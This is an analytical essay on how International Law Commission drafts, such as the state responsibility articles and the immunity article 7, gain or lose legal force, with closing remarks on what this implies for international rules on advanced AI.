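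The ICJ applied these conditions in a dispute about the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams around Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment and to drinking water, and later pleaded necessity. Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place, both accepted that the ILC's draft set out the right conditions. In 1997 the ICJ held that these conditions reflected custom. It then rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were neither certain nor imminent enough and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them.

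Neither side had given the ICJ any reason to test the draft against state practice. Four years later, the ILC adopted the final version as article 25 and cited the ICJ's judgment in the commentary. Because each body relied on the other, their endorsements are weaker evidence for the rule than if each had examined state practice separately, though this does not make the rule wrong.

Arbitral tribunals made 13 of the 14 references to article 25 that the United Nations counted in decisions between 2001 and January 2016. Several foreign investors had taken Argentina to arbitration over emergency measures during its 2001–2002 economic crisis, and Argentina pleaded necessity. The CMS tribunal rejected the plea, while the LG&E tribunal accepted it for part of the crisis. Paddeu and Tams point out that tribunals have been notably inconsistent on necessity and that the article itself may be part of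 the problem. A text can therefore become the standard reference on a question before lawyers agree on how to apply it.

### Should states turn the articles into a treaty?

Governments have argued since 2001 about whether to adopt a treaty. By 2022, more than 90 states had expressly supported one, including the African Group, the Latin American and Caribbean states, France and Russia, according to Paddeu and Tams. The smaller group of opponents included most European governments, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Malaysia. They could still prevent a treaty because the Sixth Committee decides the matter by consensus.

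The Committee took up the question again in October and November 2025. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the debate, reports that supporters of a treaty wanted all states to be able to negotiate as equals. They expected a treaty to make the law more certain, and several wanted to add a procedure for settling disputes, which would make the rules harder to abuse. Some warned that if the Committee kept failing to act, it would look uninterested and damage both its own credibility and the ILC's.

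Opponents replied that negotiations could upset a careful balance and expose disagreements that courts had so far worked around. Several thought a treaty unnecessary because courts and governments already used the articles, which in their view largely reflected customary law. Some delegations suggested, as a compromise, that the Assembly adopt the articles as a declaration without reopening the text.

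Crawford shared the opponents' concern and predicted that a conference could turn into "diplomatic farce". The risk seems real, because a treaty with few ratifications would give any state in a dispute a new argument that the rules do not bind it. But only a treaty could add a binding procedure for disputes, and states that joined would have explicitly consented to the rules. Such consent matters to governments which object that courts can turn an expert text into law without asking them.

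The Committee postponed the decision. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* records that the Committee approved a resolution without a vote on 21 November 2025 and that the Assembly adopted it on 15 December. A working group is due to take up the question again in 2028, in four meetings on consecutive days, "with a view to taking a decision". The Committee had given its 2025 working group the same aim.

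### Why do courts rely on a non-binding text?

The legal scholar David Caron found it paradoxical that the articles on state responsibility might have more influence as a non-binding text than as a treaty. His explanation, in 2002, was that judges have to decide the cases in front of them, and when they find little other authority on a question they "will turn to whatever is available". Caron worried that the articles looked so much like finished law that judges would apply them without examining the underlying disagreements. States do not ratify such articles, so limited support for them is harder to see than it would be for a treaty with few ratifications.

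Bordin agrees that judges look for a written text because custom is uncertain. Finding a rule in the conduct of 193 states is extremely difficult, and even the ICJ rarely surveys the practice in depth. Bordin argues that judges choose the ILC's text in particular partly because of how the ILC works. States elect its members from every region and comment on its drafts for years, so the result looks more representative than a professor's book. Judges also choose the text because it consists of clear rules that they can apply directly. The ILC normally tries to adopt its provisions by consensus, and the finished wording does not show how much its members disagreed.

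Paddeu and Tams think Caron overstated the paradox. They argue that the articles' authority comes from states as well as the ILC, since governments took part in the drafting and have continued to use the text.

Citations provide a rough test of these explanations. If the ILC's standing were enough, courts should be fairly willing to cite any of the articles. If judges mainly want help with the questions before them, citations should cluster around a few common problems. The table gives United Nations figures for January 2001 to January 2016. "Parties" means the states, investors and others arguing a case.

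| Article | Subject | References by parties | References in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Conduct of state organs | 63 | 49 |
| 31 | Duty to make full reparation | 54 | 32 |
| 5 | Others exercising government powers | 31 | 25 |
| 25 | Necessity | 24 | 14 |
| 30 | Duty to stop the breach | 32 | 2 |
| 41 | Duties of other states after the gravest breaches | 19 | 1 |
| 48 | Claims by states not directly injured | 12 | 1 |
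| 54 | Measures by states not directly injured | 5 | 0 |

Courts and tribunals mostly cited the articles that define whose conduct counts as the state's and those on reparation. Ten of the 59 articles were not cited in any decision, including those on self-defence, distress and coercing another state. This pattern fits Caron's explanation. Arbitral tribunals produced 264 of the 392 references in decisions. These tribunals include those that hear claims by foreign investors, who usually have to prove that the state was behind the conduct and owes them compensation.

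The choice of court explains much of the difference in how often decisions cite particular articles. Controversy alone does not explain it. Few decisions cite the more controversial articles, such as those allowing states to act over breaches that did not injure them directly, but few cite article 30 either, and its duty to stop a breach is hardly controversial. Parties before the ICJ referred to the articles 370 times, while the ICJ's own decisions did so only 18 times. For arbitral tribunals, the figures were 305 and 264. Parties raised articles 30, 41 and 48 mostly or entirely before the ICJ, which seldom names the ILC's articles even when it follows them. In 2004, for example, the ICJ advised that states must not recognise or assist the situation that Israel had created by building a wall in occupied Palestinian territory. This advice closely matches article 41, but the ICJ did not cite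 it.

Low citation counts are therefore poor evidence that courts reject an article. High counts are also imperfect evidence of acceptance, since the UN's tally includes cases in which someone mentioned an article only to call it irrelevant. Courts also do not always read the text closely. In a 2022 judgment, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights listed a wrongful act, a link to the state, and damage as the three conditions for state responsibility. It attributed them to the ILC's articles and called them generally accepted custom. But the ILC had deliberately left damage out of its general definition, because a state can break some obligations without harming anyone, for instance by failing to pass a law that a treaty requires. The court invoked the articles' authority for a condition they do not contain, which is roughly the problem Caron predicted.

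Caron's explanation accounts well for when courts cite the articles, but Bordin's better explains why they choose an ILC text over a textbook or a private code. A private group drafting rules on AI could match the ILC's clear wording, but it could not easily obtain the years of comments from governments that the ILC receives.

### Sea-level rise: a study that helped create its own evidence

The cases so far concern rules with decades of practice behind them, but the ILC's work on sea-level rise dealt with a newer problem. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, coastal states measure their fishing and seabed zones from baselines along the shore. The Convention's drafters did not foresee that climate change would move the shore. If the baselines moved inland with it, low-lying island states could lose large areas of ocean along with their land.

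The ILC began its study when few states had taken a position. Between 2020 and 2024 its study group issued papers and invited governments to respond. The Pacific Islands Forum, an organisation of governments in the region, adopted a declaration in 2021 on preserving maritime zones as the sea rises, and another in 2023 supporting the continued statehood of countries losing their land. An alliance of small island states followed with its own declaration in 2024. In its final report, the study group used such declarations as evidence of state practice and concluded that neither the Convention nor custom requires states to redraw their baselines when the coast retreats.

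Jalloh writes in *The International Law Commission's Seventy-Sixth (2025) Session* that the study itself generated a body of practice. That is plausible, but the island states had their own strong reasons to make these declarations, and one of them had asked for the study. The ILC probably gave them a forum and some legal language for a position they would have wanted to take anyway.

The ICJ reached the same conclusion in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said it was aware of the ILC's work, and found that parties to the Convention "are under no obligation to update such charts" once they have properly established their zones. The ILC had adopted the study group's final report only in May of that year, so the ICJ's support came unusually quickly.

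Several of the ICJ's judges had previously served on the ILC, and some had worked on this topic, so the court's opinion was not a fully independent check on the ILC's study. In the passage that echoed the study, the court was interpreting an existing treaty and did not hold that the declarations had created a new custom. Its advisory opinions also do not bind states. Even so, a government that wanted to challenge an island state's maritime zones would now have to argue against both the ICJ and the ILC.

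### Conditions for hardening

Most of these texts gained force because the same legal questions kept coming up before courts or tribunals that had the power to answer them. That power normally rests on consent that states have given elsewhere. Investors could sue Argentina, for example, because it had signed investment treaties allowing them to. The rules were also general enough to still apply when the facts changed, and governments had commented on them before judges had to apply them. It also helped when the opposing sides accepted the wording, as Hungary and Slovakia did. Sea-level rise had no similar series of lawsuits, but the General Assembly was able to ask the ICJ for an opinion on climate change, and the states most at risk largely wanted the same answer.

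Some courts could already hear cases about AI. An AI developer might bring an investment claim against a foreign government that banned its model, but the tribunal would mainly judge how the government had treated the developer. If one state failed to stop an AI system from harming another state, the injured state would need a court with jurisdiction over both. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are based, accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and there is no established line of such disputes. The General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, but the states with the most influence over AI are less likely to agree on the answer than the Pacific islands were on climate change. Expert rules on AI would therefore probably become binding sooner through treaties or national laws than through repeated use in international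 courts.

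## Why have some expert drafts stalled?

Expert drafts have stalled at three points. The ILC sometimes gives up on a topic before finishing it. More often, it finishes a text but governments put off deciding what to do with it. A few drafts have become treaties that too few states were willing to ratify.

### A topic the ILC abandoned

In 2017 the ILC began work on who should answer for a state's past wrongs when that state breaks up or merges with another. It had already drafted treaties on related questions, but the one on the old state's property and debts, adopted in 1983, has never entered into force.

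The special rapporteur, Pavel Šturma, proposed draft articles. In 2022 the International Law Commission (ILC) recast them as guidelines, and Šturma left at the end of that year when his term expired. The ILC then gave the topic to a working group instead of appointing a new rapporteur. According to the ILC, the group met only once in the shortened 2025 session. In 2026 the ILC adopted the group's report and decided not to pursue the topic further.

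Members had complained of a lack of consistent practice, which arose because states seldom break up, and those that do often settle old claims by special agreement. In the Danube dams case, for example, Slovakia and Hungary had agreed that Slovakia alone took over Czechoslovakia's rights and obligations on the project, so the ICJ did not need a general rule. Turning the articles into guidelines did not solve this problem, because guidelines also have to recommend an answer, and the drafters had little practice to base one on.

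The ILC rarely abandons a topic outright. It had completed 43 topics and discontinued five by July 2020, including the right of asylum and shared oil and gas among those discontinued, according to Crema's *The ILC's New Way of Codifying International Law, the Motives Behind It*.

### Texts that governments leave on the agenda

Finished drafts are more likely to stall in the Sixth Committee. For example, the ILC completed its articles on diplomatic protection, the right of a state to take up the claim of a citizen or company that another state has injured, in 2006 and recommended a treaty. According to the UN Sixth Committee's *Diplomatic protection*, the Assembly took note of the articles that year and put the subject on its next agenda. The subject was still on the agenda in November 2025, when the Committee adopted another resolution without a vote.

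The Assembly had begun postponing such decisions a few years earlier. In 1999 the ILC finished articles on the nationality of people whose territory passes from one state to another, and recommended that the Assembly adopt them as a declaration. Many governments agreed, but others wanted a treaty. In 2000 the Assembly took note of the articles and left the question of a treaty for later. In 2001 the ILC itself recommended much the same approach for its articles on state responsibility, and later for several other texts.

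Postponing a decision lets governments avoid a vote that would divide them. But the subject typically comes back only every three years, and delegates often do little work on it in between. By then some governments have sent new delegates, who may just repeat their predecessors' positions. The Assembly did reach a decision on an earlier ILC draft, on diplomatic couriers and their sealed bags. Governments held informal talks on it every year from 1990 to 1992, and in 1995 the Assembly decided against a treaty, which at least made the draft's status clear.

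Governments can also show that they dislike a text without formally rejecting it. In 2014 the ILC completed draft articles on when a state may expel foreigners. Most governments opposed turning them into a treaty. Some thought the ILC had struck the wrong balance between human rights and border control, or had proposed too much new law. Several complained that it had ignored their earlier comments. The Assembly usually attaches the ILC's articles to its resolution and commends them to governments, but this time it did neither and only took note of the ILC's recommendation.

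### What can the Assembly do with a finished text?

In 2022 the Assembly asked the UN Secretariat to report on all the Assembly's procedural options for the state responsibility articles, based on how it had handled earlier ILC texts. The Secretariat set out those options in a note, A/80/76, in time for the debate of October 2025. The Assembly has convened conferences on some earlier drafts and postponed decisions on others, but it has also rejected some outright, sent one back to the ILC for redrafting and asked the ILC to comment on points that governments could not settle.

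Romania told the Sixth Committee that, according to the note, the ILC has a practice of advising the Assembly to reflect before deciding on a treaty. It added that this period has no time limit, and that the note presents none of the options as mandatory or inherently preferable. Romania concluded that states should leave the articles on state responsibility as they are. The United Kingdom also preferred to leave them alone, and called the note valuable but said it would not agree with every aspect of it. A government that wants a treaty could presumably find precedents in the note too, so it is unlikely to settle the argument.

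Crema's tally of the 43 completed topics from 1949 to July 2020 shows roughly how often each outcome has occurred.

| Outcome | Topics |
|---|---|
| Articles that led to a treaty | 16 |
| Articles that had not led to a treaty | 12 |
| Guidelines or principles | 3 |
| Studies, including some sets of conclusions | 6 |
| Other texts, such as legal opinions and model rules | 6 |

On these figures, more than half of the ILC's sets of articles eventually led to a treaty, but none completed after 1994 has yet become one. The most recent successes in the tally are the state immunity convention and the statute of the International Criminal Court, and the ILC had finished its drafts for both by that year.

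### Treaties that few states joined

Even after states adopt a treaty, it may take many years to get enough ratifications to enter into force. The ILC spent more than two decades on the law of international watercourses (rivers and lakes that countries share) and finished in 1994. The resulting convention requires states to use shared water equitably, take appropriate measures to avoid significant harm to their neighbours, and warn them about projects that could affect them. The Assembly adopted it in May 1997 by 103 votes to 3, with 27 abstentions.

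Burundi, China and Turkey were the only states to vote against the convention. China and Turkey control the upper reaches of major rivers, so the convention would have restricted them for the benefit of countries downstream. It needed 35 ratifications to enter into force and took seventeen years to get them. Viet Nam, which lies downstream of China on the Mekong, provided the 35th in May 2014, and the convention took effect that August.

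Like the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the watercourses convention influenced the ICJ before it took effect. In September 1997, four months after the convention was adopted, the ICJ cited it in the Danube judgment as evidence of how the law on shared rivers was developing, although it did not yet bind Hungary or Slovakia.

The convention on state immunity has had even more trouble. The ILC finished its articles in 1991 and recommended a conference, but governments disagreed on several points, including how to decide whether a contract is commercial. They worked on these disagreements for thirteen years in working groups and a special committee, and asked the ILC for advice. The subject was on the Assembly's agenda every year of that period except 1995 and 1996, and the work produced a convention in December 2004.

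But the convention needs thirty ratifications to enter into force, and just over twenty states had joined by 2020. Van Douwen notes in *'What's a Guideline Anyway?'* that it was still not in force in 2025. National courts already decide immunity cases under their own statutes and under custom, so many governments may see little reason to hurry, even with the drafting problems solved.

### How two waiting drafts moved again

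Two other ILC texts appeared to be stuck in the Sixth Committee until the Assembly agreed in December 2024 to negotiate treaties based on them.

One draft concerns crimes against humanity, acts such as murder, torture and enslavement committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Genocide has had its own treaty since 1948, but no treaty requires states in general to prevent and punish crimes against humanity. From the start, the ILC intended its articles to become a treaty, and it finished them in 2019. According to Crema, several states, including Egypt, Russia and Turkey, had already shown their opposition.

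For three years the Sixth Committee only took note of the text. In 2021 its coordinators held seven rounds of informal consultations but found no consensus. Mexico dissociated itself from that year's resolution and, according to the United Nations, complained that the pattern contributed to gridlock over the ILC's work in general.

Supporters then obtained substantial time to discuss the contents, which the drafts on diplomatic protection and state responsibility had lacked. The Committee held extra sessions in April 2023 and April 2024, where governments went through the articles in detail. The Assembly later agreed to hold a treaty conference for three weeks in 2028 and another three in 2029, with preparatory meetings in January 2026 and April 2027. In November 2025 the Committee adopted a further decision on the subject without a vote, although Iran, Russia and Sierra Leone made statements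 explaining their positions, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Summaries of meetings* (2026). If the conference keeps to its timetable, a treaty will arrive about ten years after the ILC finished its work, and ratification will take longer still.

The other text, which the ILC completed in 2016, deals with protecting people in disasters. Under its articles, a state hit by a disaster must protect people on its territory and must seek outside help if the disaster manifestly exceeds its capacity to respond. The state may attach conditions to that help but may not refuse it arbitrarily. The articles are sensitive because governments worry about foreign interference when they are weak.

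The Assembly set the end of 2027 as the deadline for concluding this treaty. In November 2025 Jamaica introduced a resolution on the next steps. Russia proposed amendments but withdrew them, and the Committee adopted the resolution without a vote. A working group met from 6 to 10 April 2026 and went through six clusters of issues. China, Iran and the African Group spoke on all six, while the United States is not listed among the speakers on any. On the last day the Committee approved the group's recommendation. In late 2026 the disaster treaty is closer to its deadline than the one on crimes against humanity, but governments have only about a year to finish a text they had previously failed to agree on for eight years.

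In both cases, a group of governments kept asking for a decision and persuaded the Committee to set aside whole days to discuss the substance. The working group on state responsibility met only three times during the 2025 session. Extra meetings can show which objections governments would negotiate over, though they cannot remove a real conflict of interest.

### Why did the ILC turn to softer texts?

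While these drafts waited, the ILC changed what it produced. *The Changing Form of the International Law Commission's Work* (Cogan, 2014) reports that from about 2001 the ILC mostly stopped recommending that states convene a treaty conference straight away, and that a few years later it began to replace draft articles with conclusions, guidelines and principles. By 2013, draft articles were "distinctly in the minority" among its current topics.

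The shift away from draft articles was slower than this may suggest. The lists in Cogan and Crema together show nine sets of articles completed between 2000 and mid-2020, and eight texts in other forms. The change has been clearer since then. Of the eight topics under way in July 2020, only the immunity of state officials ended in draft articles. The ILC dropped succession and completed the other six as conclusions, guidelines, principles or a study. Articles are still being proposed, though. In 2026, the rapporteur on piracy proposed eighteen in a single report.

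Helfer and Meyer (2016), in *The Evolution of Codification*, explain the ILC's behaviour with principal-agent theory, which social scientists use to study how one body (the principal, here the Assembly) delegates work to another (the agent, here the ILC). In their account, the ILC moved from draft treaties to conclusions and guidelines because the Assembly was deadlocked. The ILC had an incentive to do so, because a draft treaty achieves its purpose only if governments agree to negotiate, settle on a text and ratify it, while guidelines can be useful to a judge as soon as the ILC publishes them. A divided Assembly will also find it hard to agree to tell the ILC to stop.

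The timing supports this theory, since the Assembly postponed its decision on the nationality articles in 2000, before the ILC changed its recommendations. But deadlock does not explain all of the ILC's choices. The ILC later recommended treaties on diplomatic protection, disasters and crimes against humanity, even as earlier drafts accumulated in the Sixth Committee.

Cogan also suspects that the ILC thought states were losing interest in treaties, but puts more weight on whom it wanted to reach. By choosing softer forms, the ILC was "bypassing the direct control of states" and addressing judges, lawyers, officials and academics. The ILC's own explanation for its conclusions on custom supports this reading. It said they would guide lawyers and judges who did not specialize in international law.

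Crema argues that the ILC changed course in response to what states now expect of it, rather than independently. States increasingly draft detailed new rules in bilateral or regional negotiations, and look to the ILC for a clear statement of general law that courts can use. The guidelines on protecting the atmosphere fit this view, since the ILC took up the subject in 2013 on the understanding that it would produce only guidelines. Cogan himself notes that the Assembly went along with the shift. It is therefore hard to tell whether the ILC was escaping governments' control or giving them what they wanted.

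A change in subjects may be part of the explanation. Much of the ILC's recent work is about legal method, such as how to identify custom or interpret a treaty, and it would be odd to ask states to ratify a treaty on how judges should reason. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the ILC sometimes changed the form while keeping the subject. In the 1970s, it wrote draft articles on most-favoured-nation clauses, which promise a country treatment as good as any other country gets. When it returned to these clauses, it produced a short study in 2015.

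Van Douwen, who has worked as a legal assistant to an ILC member since 2024, read the ILC's debates on form back to 1950. She argues that members disagree about what the ILC is for, but debate labels instead of settling that question. The labels are vague enough for members with different views to accept the same one. One member may see "guidelines" as a summary of existing law, while another sees them as advice on what the law should become. Some governments and members have said that softer texts should stick to existing law, and others that such texts leave more room for new rules.

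She also points out that only two of the ILC's first six projects ended as draft articles, so the years in which it wrote almost nothing else look more like a phase than its usual practice. Her argument explains well why the ILC has never defined its labels, despite repeated requests from governments, but it explains less well why the choice among them shifted after 2000. The Assembly's failure to act on finished drafts is probably the best single explanation for that shift. Helfer and Meyer differ from Crema mainly over whether this failure amounts to deadlock or to a preference.

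### Which causes would apply to AI?

A lack of state practice would be a problem for an AI draft, though probably for less time than it was for the drafts on state succession. States break up only a few times in a generation, whereas governments are already writing AI laws and testing models, so the experts should have more practice to draw on as they work. The risk is that they write detailed rules before governments have tried any. Drafters could avoid the problem by openly proposing new law, as the ILC does when it drafts a treaty, but they would then depend on governments to adopt it.

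The interests of a few powerful states are a more serious obstacle. The watercourses convention could enter into force without China and Turkey because it needed ratification by any 35 states. A treaty on advanced AI with the same threshold could take effect without the United States or China, but it would then bind neither of the governments best placed to control the leading developers. Negotiators could instead require particular states to ratify before the treaty takes effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires this of 44 listed states, and it has still not entered into force because some of them have not ratified. Expert drafters can't remove this obstacle, but they could reduce it by choosing duties that the states with leading developers might want from each other, such as warnings about dangerous incidents.

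An AI text could also stall without a determined opponent if nobody insisted on a decision. It would need a group of states willing to introduce resolutions year after year, as the supporters of the crimes against humanity draft did. The general interest that many governments now show in AI at the UN would not be enough. Such a group would do well to ask for annual meetings and a deadline as soon as the experts deliver their text. If governments first discussed the text in 2028 and returned to it after the usual three years, in 2031, developers would probably have retired most of the systems the experts had in mind.

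## Do expert drafters make law that states never agreed to?

Expert drafters cannot bind states by themselves, but courts sometimes treat their drafts as law before most governments have accepted the rules. Critics therefore care about who writes the drafts and whether the drafters admit when they are proposing something new. The ILC's articles on the immunity of state officials, finished in 2026, have revived both concerns.

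### Immunity and the most serious crimes

International law gives officials two kinds of immunity from the criminal courts of other countries. Personal immunity covers everything a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister does, and ends when they leave office. Functional immunity covers only official acts, but protects officials of every rank and continues after they leave office. Draft article 7 (article 6 in the final text) removes functional immunity for nine crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade. Under this article, a German court could try a retired foreign general for ordering torture, but a serving foreign president would still have personal immunity.

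On 28 April 2026 the International Law Commission provisionally adopted the article by 23 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions. The ILC rarely votes, but it had already voted on this article in 2017. Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin point out in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* that the earlier vote was 21 to 8, with one abstention. They also note that only 12 of the 34 members from 2017 were still serving, so the drop in opposition may owe more to turnover than to persuasion.

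Opponents argue that states do not follow this exception in practice. The International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3729th meeting* (2026) covers the debate on the day before the vote. In that debate, Bimal Patel of India argued that many of the supporting court cases, including trials after the Second World War, rested on some form of consent by the accused's own state, such as a treaty or the terms of a surrender. If so, they do not show courts overriding immunity. Patel also complained that nobody had studied the cases that prosecutors chose not to bring. For example, a French prosecutor had written that immunity protected Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, for what he had done in office.

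The evidence for the exception also comes mostly from Europe. *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the Chinese legal scholar Hua Deng, lists the recent court practice that the special rapporteur relied on, which comes from nine countries, seven of them European. Carlos Argüello Gómez of Nicaragua told the ILC that the cases had targeted only officials from developing countries whose governments were at odds with the prosecuting state.

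By the count of Evgeny Zagaynov, the ILC's Russian member, only three ILC members had said in 2025 that the article reflected custom, while at least ten had said it did not. He also counted 54 government delegations that discussed the article in the Sixth Committee that year, of which 8 called it custom, 15 said it was not and the rest took no position. Zagaynov opposed the article, so his figures need independent checking, but other sources also show a wide split. The Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* lists Brazil, Israel, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States among the states that do not accept it as custom.

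In October 2026 Russia told the United Nations that the court decisions in the ILC's commentary violated existing law, and that the ILC had ignored the great majority of states, which have no such cases. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because under the ILC's own conclusions on custom, inaction counts as practice only if it is deliberate. Many countries may never have had a suspect on their territory. The letter about Rumsfeld is better evidence, because the prosecutor gave immunity as the reason for not prosecuting.

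### Is it enough that the article is only a proposal?

Some members who voted for the article do not claim it is already customary law. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Explanation of vote by Mario Oyarzábal on Draft Article 7*, supported it as "a desirable progressive development". But he was not persuaded that there was even a trend in state practice towards the exception, and he wanted the commentary to distinguish the articles that reflected customary law from those that were new.

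Records of the International Law Commission (ILC) from 2025 contain a more confident defence, according to which at least 22 states had expressly supported the article, more had done so implicitly, and the ILC should not focus on whether to call it custom. This count and Zagaynov's can both be right, because a government can want a rule without believing that it already exists.

The special rapporteur, Claudio Grossman, also saw merit in leaving out the label. He reasoned that the articles were meant to become a treaty, so states would have ample opportunity to discuss them. Alejandro Celorio Alcántara, the legal adviser to Mexico's foreign ministry, makes a more general version of this argument in Völkerrechtsblog's *Counsel to sovereign states* (2021), where he describes the ILC as counsel to states, with no power to bind them.

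Supporters can also point to safeguards elsewhere in the text. A state that wants to prosecute a foreign official must normally notify the official's government first (Fife, 2026, *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*). It may delay if notifying the government would compromise the investigation, but must give notice immediately once the official is in custody. The official's government can then invoke immunity, waive it or ask for more information. The prosecuting state still determines whether immunity applies, so invoking it does not by itself block the prosecution.

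The argument about a future treaty isn't convincing, because courts often don't wait for treaties, as their use of the articles on state responsibility shows. A judge who wanted to try a former minister could cite article 7 next year, and a clear label in the commentary would be the simplest way to prevent it from being mistaken for settled law. On present evidence, article 7 is a proposal for new law with wide but disputed support.

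### Does codification favour the states that write first?

Timothy Meyer, who also co-wrote the principal-agent study of the ILC, thinks states codify law largely for their own benefit. In *Codifying Custom* (2012), he proposes a Capture Thesis, which holds that states often use codification to fix a version of a customary rule that suits them, at the expense of the general welfare. They can do this because the details of unwritten rules are uncertain, and whoever produces the first clear text gives everyone else a starting point for argument. Meyer considers the traditional view, that writing down a custom helps everyone by making it clearer, overstated. He calls that view the Clarification Thesis.

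Russia and China may be trying something similar with immunity. In 2026 they signed a joint declaration that all states must always respect the international rules on immunity, and sent it to the UN for circulation. Russia has also made separate agreements with several countries to guarantee officials' immunity. If judges later treat these texts as evidence of custom, governments that want strong immunity will have helped to write the law. Governments that want the exception have the same incentive to promote article 7.

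*Custom, Codification, and the Verdict of History*, a response to Meyer, accepts that capture can happen but disputes that it is a common motive for codification. It argues that Meyer's model overstates the power of capture and that codification today looks more like clarification. It also suggests that international law already limits the risk by using codification mechanisms that partly bypass state consent. Drafting by independent experts seems to be one such mechanism. If so, giving governments more control over the experts would make capture easier, even though it would answer the complaint that states never agreed to the rules.

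Evidence that states regularly support texts that go against their interests would count against Meyer. So would evidence of opponents in a dispute relying on the same text, as Hungary and Slovakia did with the ILC's conditions for necessity. Capture is probably a greater danger when governments know in advance which side of a rule they will be on. A state cannot easily write the rules on state responsibility in its own favour, because it may be bringing a claim one year and defending one the next. By contrast, an upstream country knows it will always be upstream, and China and Turkey accordingly voted against the watercourses convention.

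Even then, the states that write first are not always powerful. The Pacific island states, which few people would call strong, put their position on sea-level rise into writing early, and both the ILC and the ICJ reached the conclusion they wanted.

### Whom do the drafters represent?

The General Assembly has divided the ILC's seats among regions under a fixed formula since 1981. For each region, the table shows the number of seats for the 2023–2027 term, the number of UN members, and how many of the nine people who served as special rapporteur at any point in 2026 came from that region.

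| Region | UN members | ILC seats | Special rapporteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 9 | 2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 8 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 8 | 3 |

The Western group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, has about one ILC seat for every four countries. The Asia-Pacific group has one for every seven, although it contains more than half of the world's population. It had no special rapporteur until 30 July 2026, when the ILC appointed Masahiko Asada of Japan to lead its new topic on obligations owed to all states.

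Special rapporteurs have more influence than other members, and in the past most of the important ones were Western. All four rapporteurs on the law of treaties were British. Four of the five on state responsibility came from Italy, the Netherlands or Australia, and the fifth came from Cuba. Courts today rely heavily on the texts drafted on both topics.

Women have been even less well represented. The Assembly elected the first two women to the ILC in November 2001, a few months after the ILC finished the articles on state responsibility. Only 5 of the 30 members at the opening meeting in April 2026 were women. One seat was empty because Phoebe Okowa of Kenya had become a judge at the ICJ, and all three candidates to replace her were men. Of the nine special rapporteurs in the table, only Penelope Ridings is a woman.

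The best reply is Bordin's point that governments elect the ILC's members and comment on its drafts, which no private group can match. (Critics of the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations have complained about who wrote it too.) ILC members also don't simply vote with their region. The court cases behind article 7 were mostly European, but at least 15 of the 23 votes for it came from members outside the Western group, which has only eight seats.

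This reply addresses regional representation better than women's representation, because no quota requires governments to nominate women. It also assumes that governments use their chance to comment, which is harder for a foreign ministry with three lawyers than for one with fifty.

### How independent are the members?

A government may nominate up to four candidates for the ILC, including at most two of its own nationals. Governments also elect the members, so members who want to be re-elected have a reason not to offend governments, especially their own.

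Members have also been paid only one dollar a year since 2002, plus travel costs and a daily allowance during sessions. They therefore need income from another employer that can spare them for up to twelve weeks, often a university or a foreign ministry.

The notes on contributors in the United Nations' *Seventy Years of the International Law Commission* (2021) give some idea of the mix. They cover twelve people who were then members of the ILC. Seven were current or retired professors. Two held government posts, Zagaynov as head of the legal department at Russia's foreign ministry and Mahmoud Hmoud as Jordan's ambassador to Singapore. Another, Hussein Hassouna, is listed only as "Ambassador". The share of officials on the whole Commission may well have been higher, because an academic book probably attracts more professors than diplomats.

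Zagaynov's objections to article 7 in April 2026 were close to those that Maksim Musikhin, his successor as department head, presented for Russia in October. Two lawyers from the same ministry may sincerely agree, so the similarity doesn't prove that anyone instructed Zagaynov, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did.

Defenders of these ties usually argue that members who have worked in government know which rules governments can accept. A body made up only of academics might write a more elegant text that nobody adopts. Expert drafters also have their own preferences, which can differ from what states want.

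De Silva and Holthoefer (2024), in *Hidden figures*, used archives and interviews to study this second possibility in two cases where legal experts designed institutions or rules on international criminal law, one at the UN and one at the African Union. They found that experts' influence depended on how much the experts knew about states' preferences. Well-informed experts could choose the options closest to their own views that governments would still accept, and justify them in legal terms that governments found hard to challenge.

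The ILC treats comments from governments as a check on its members, but this finding suggests that members also use them to learn how far they can go. The immunity articles partly fit this account. Several governments worried about the procedural rules, and the drafters softened them, for example by recommending rather than requiring that immunity be invoked in writing. But they kept the most disputed part, the exception for serious crimes, and lengthened the list of crimes it covers. The drafters may have thought both decisions were right, and two cases from criminal law are a narrow basis for a general theory. Still, a long consultation is weaker evidence of states' control than it appears.

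### How much weight should a judge give to expert work?

The ILC has its own answer to some of these concerns. In April 2026 the International Law Commission adopted on first reading a list of five things that a judge should consider when weighing the work of an expert body:

- the character of the work and its normative value, for example whether it records existing law or proposes new law
- the method that the body used
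- whether the work is still relevant after later developments
- how far the members are experts in international law
- how, and on what basis, someone selected them

These are in addition to the general criteria for all such materials, which include how representative a work is, how far its authors agreed and how states received it. By these standards, article 7 should carry modest weight as evidence of custom. The ILC has a strong mandate and a careful procedure, but both its members and governments were divided over the article.

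The drafting history shows how hard it is to turn independence into a legal test. An early version referred to the "care and objectivity" of the work, but members thought a judge could only assess this subjectively, so they settled on "methodology". They also removed a reference to "independent experts", because they thought the requirement that experts serve in their personal capacity already covered it. Someone suggested considering how far a work tries to state existing law. The drafters agreed that this mattered but left it to the commentary, since some expert bodies do not try to state existing law.

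The list does not directly cover who employs the experts or what they stand to gain. A judge could consider this under selection or method, but only if the judge thought to do so. An engineer on leave from an AI company could still count as serving in a personal capacity.

### Who could draft rules for advanced AI?

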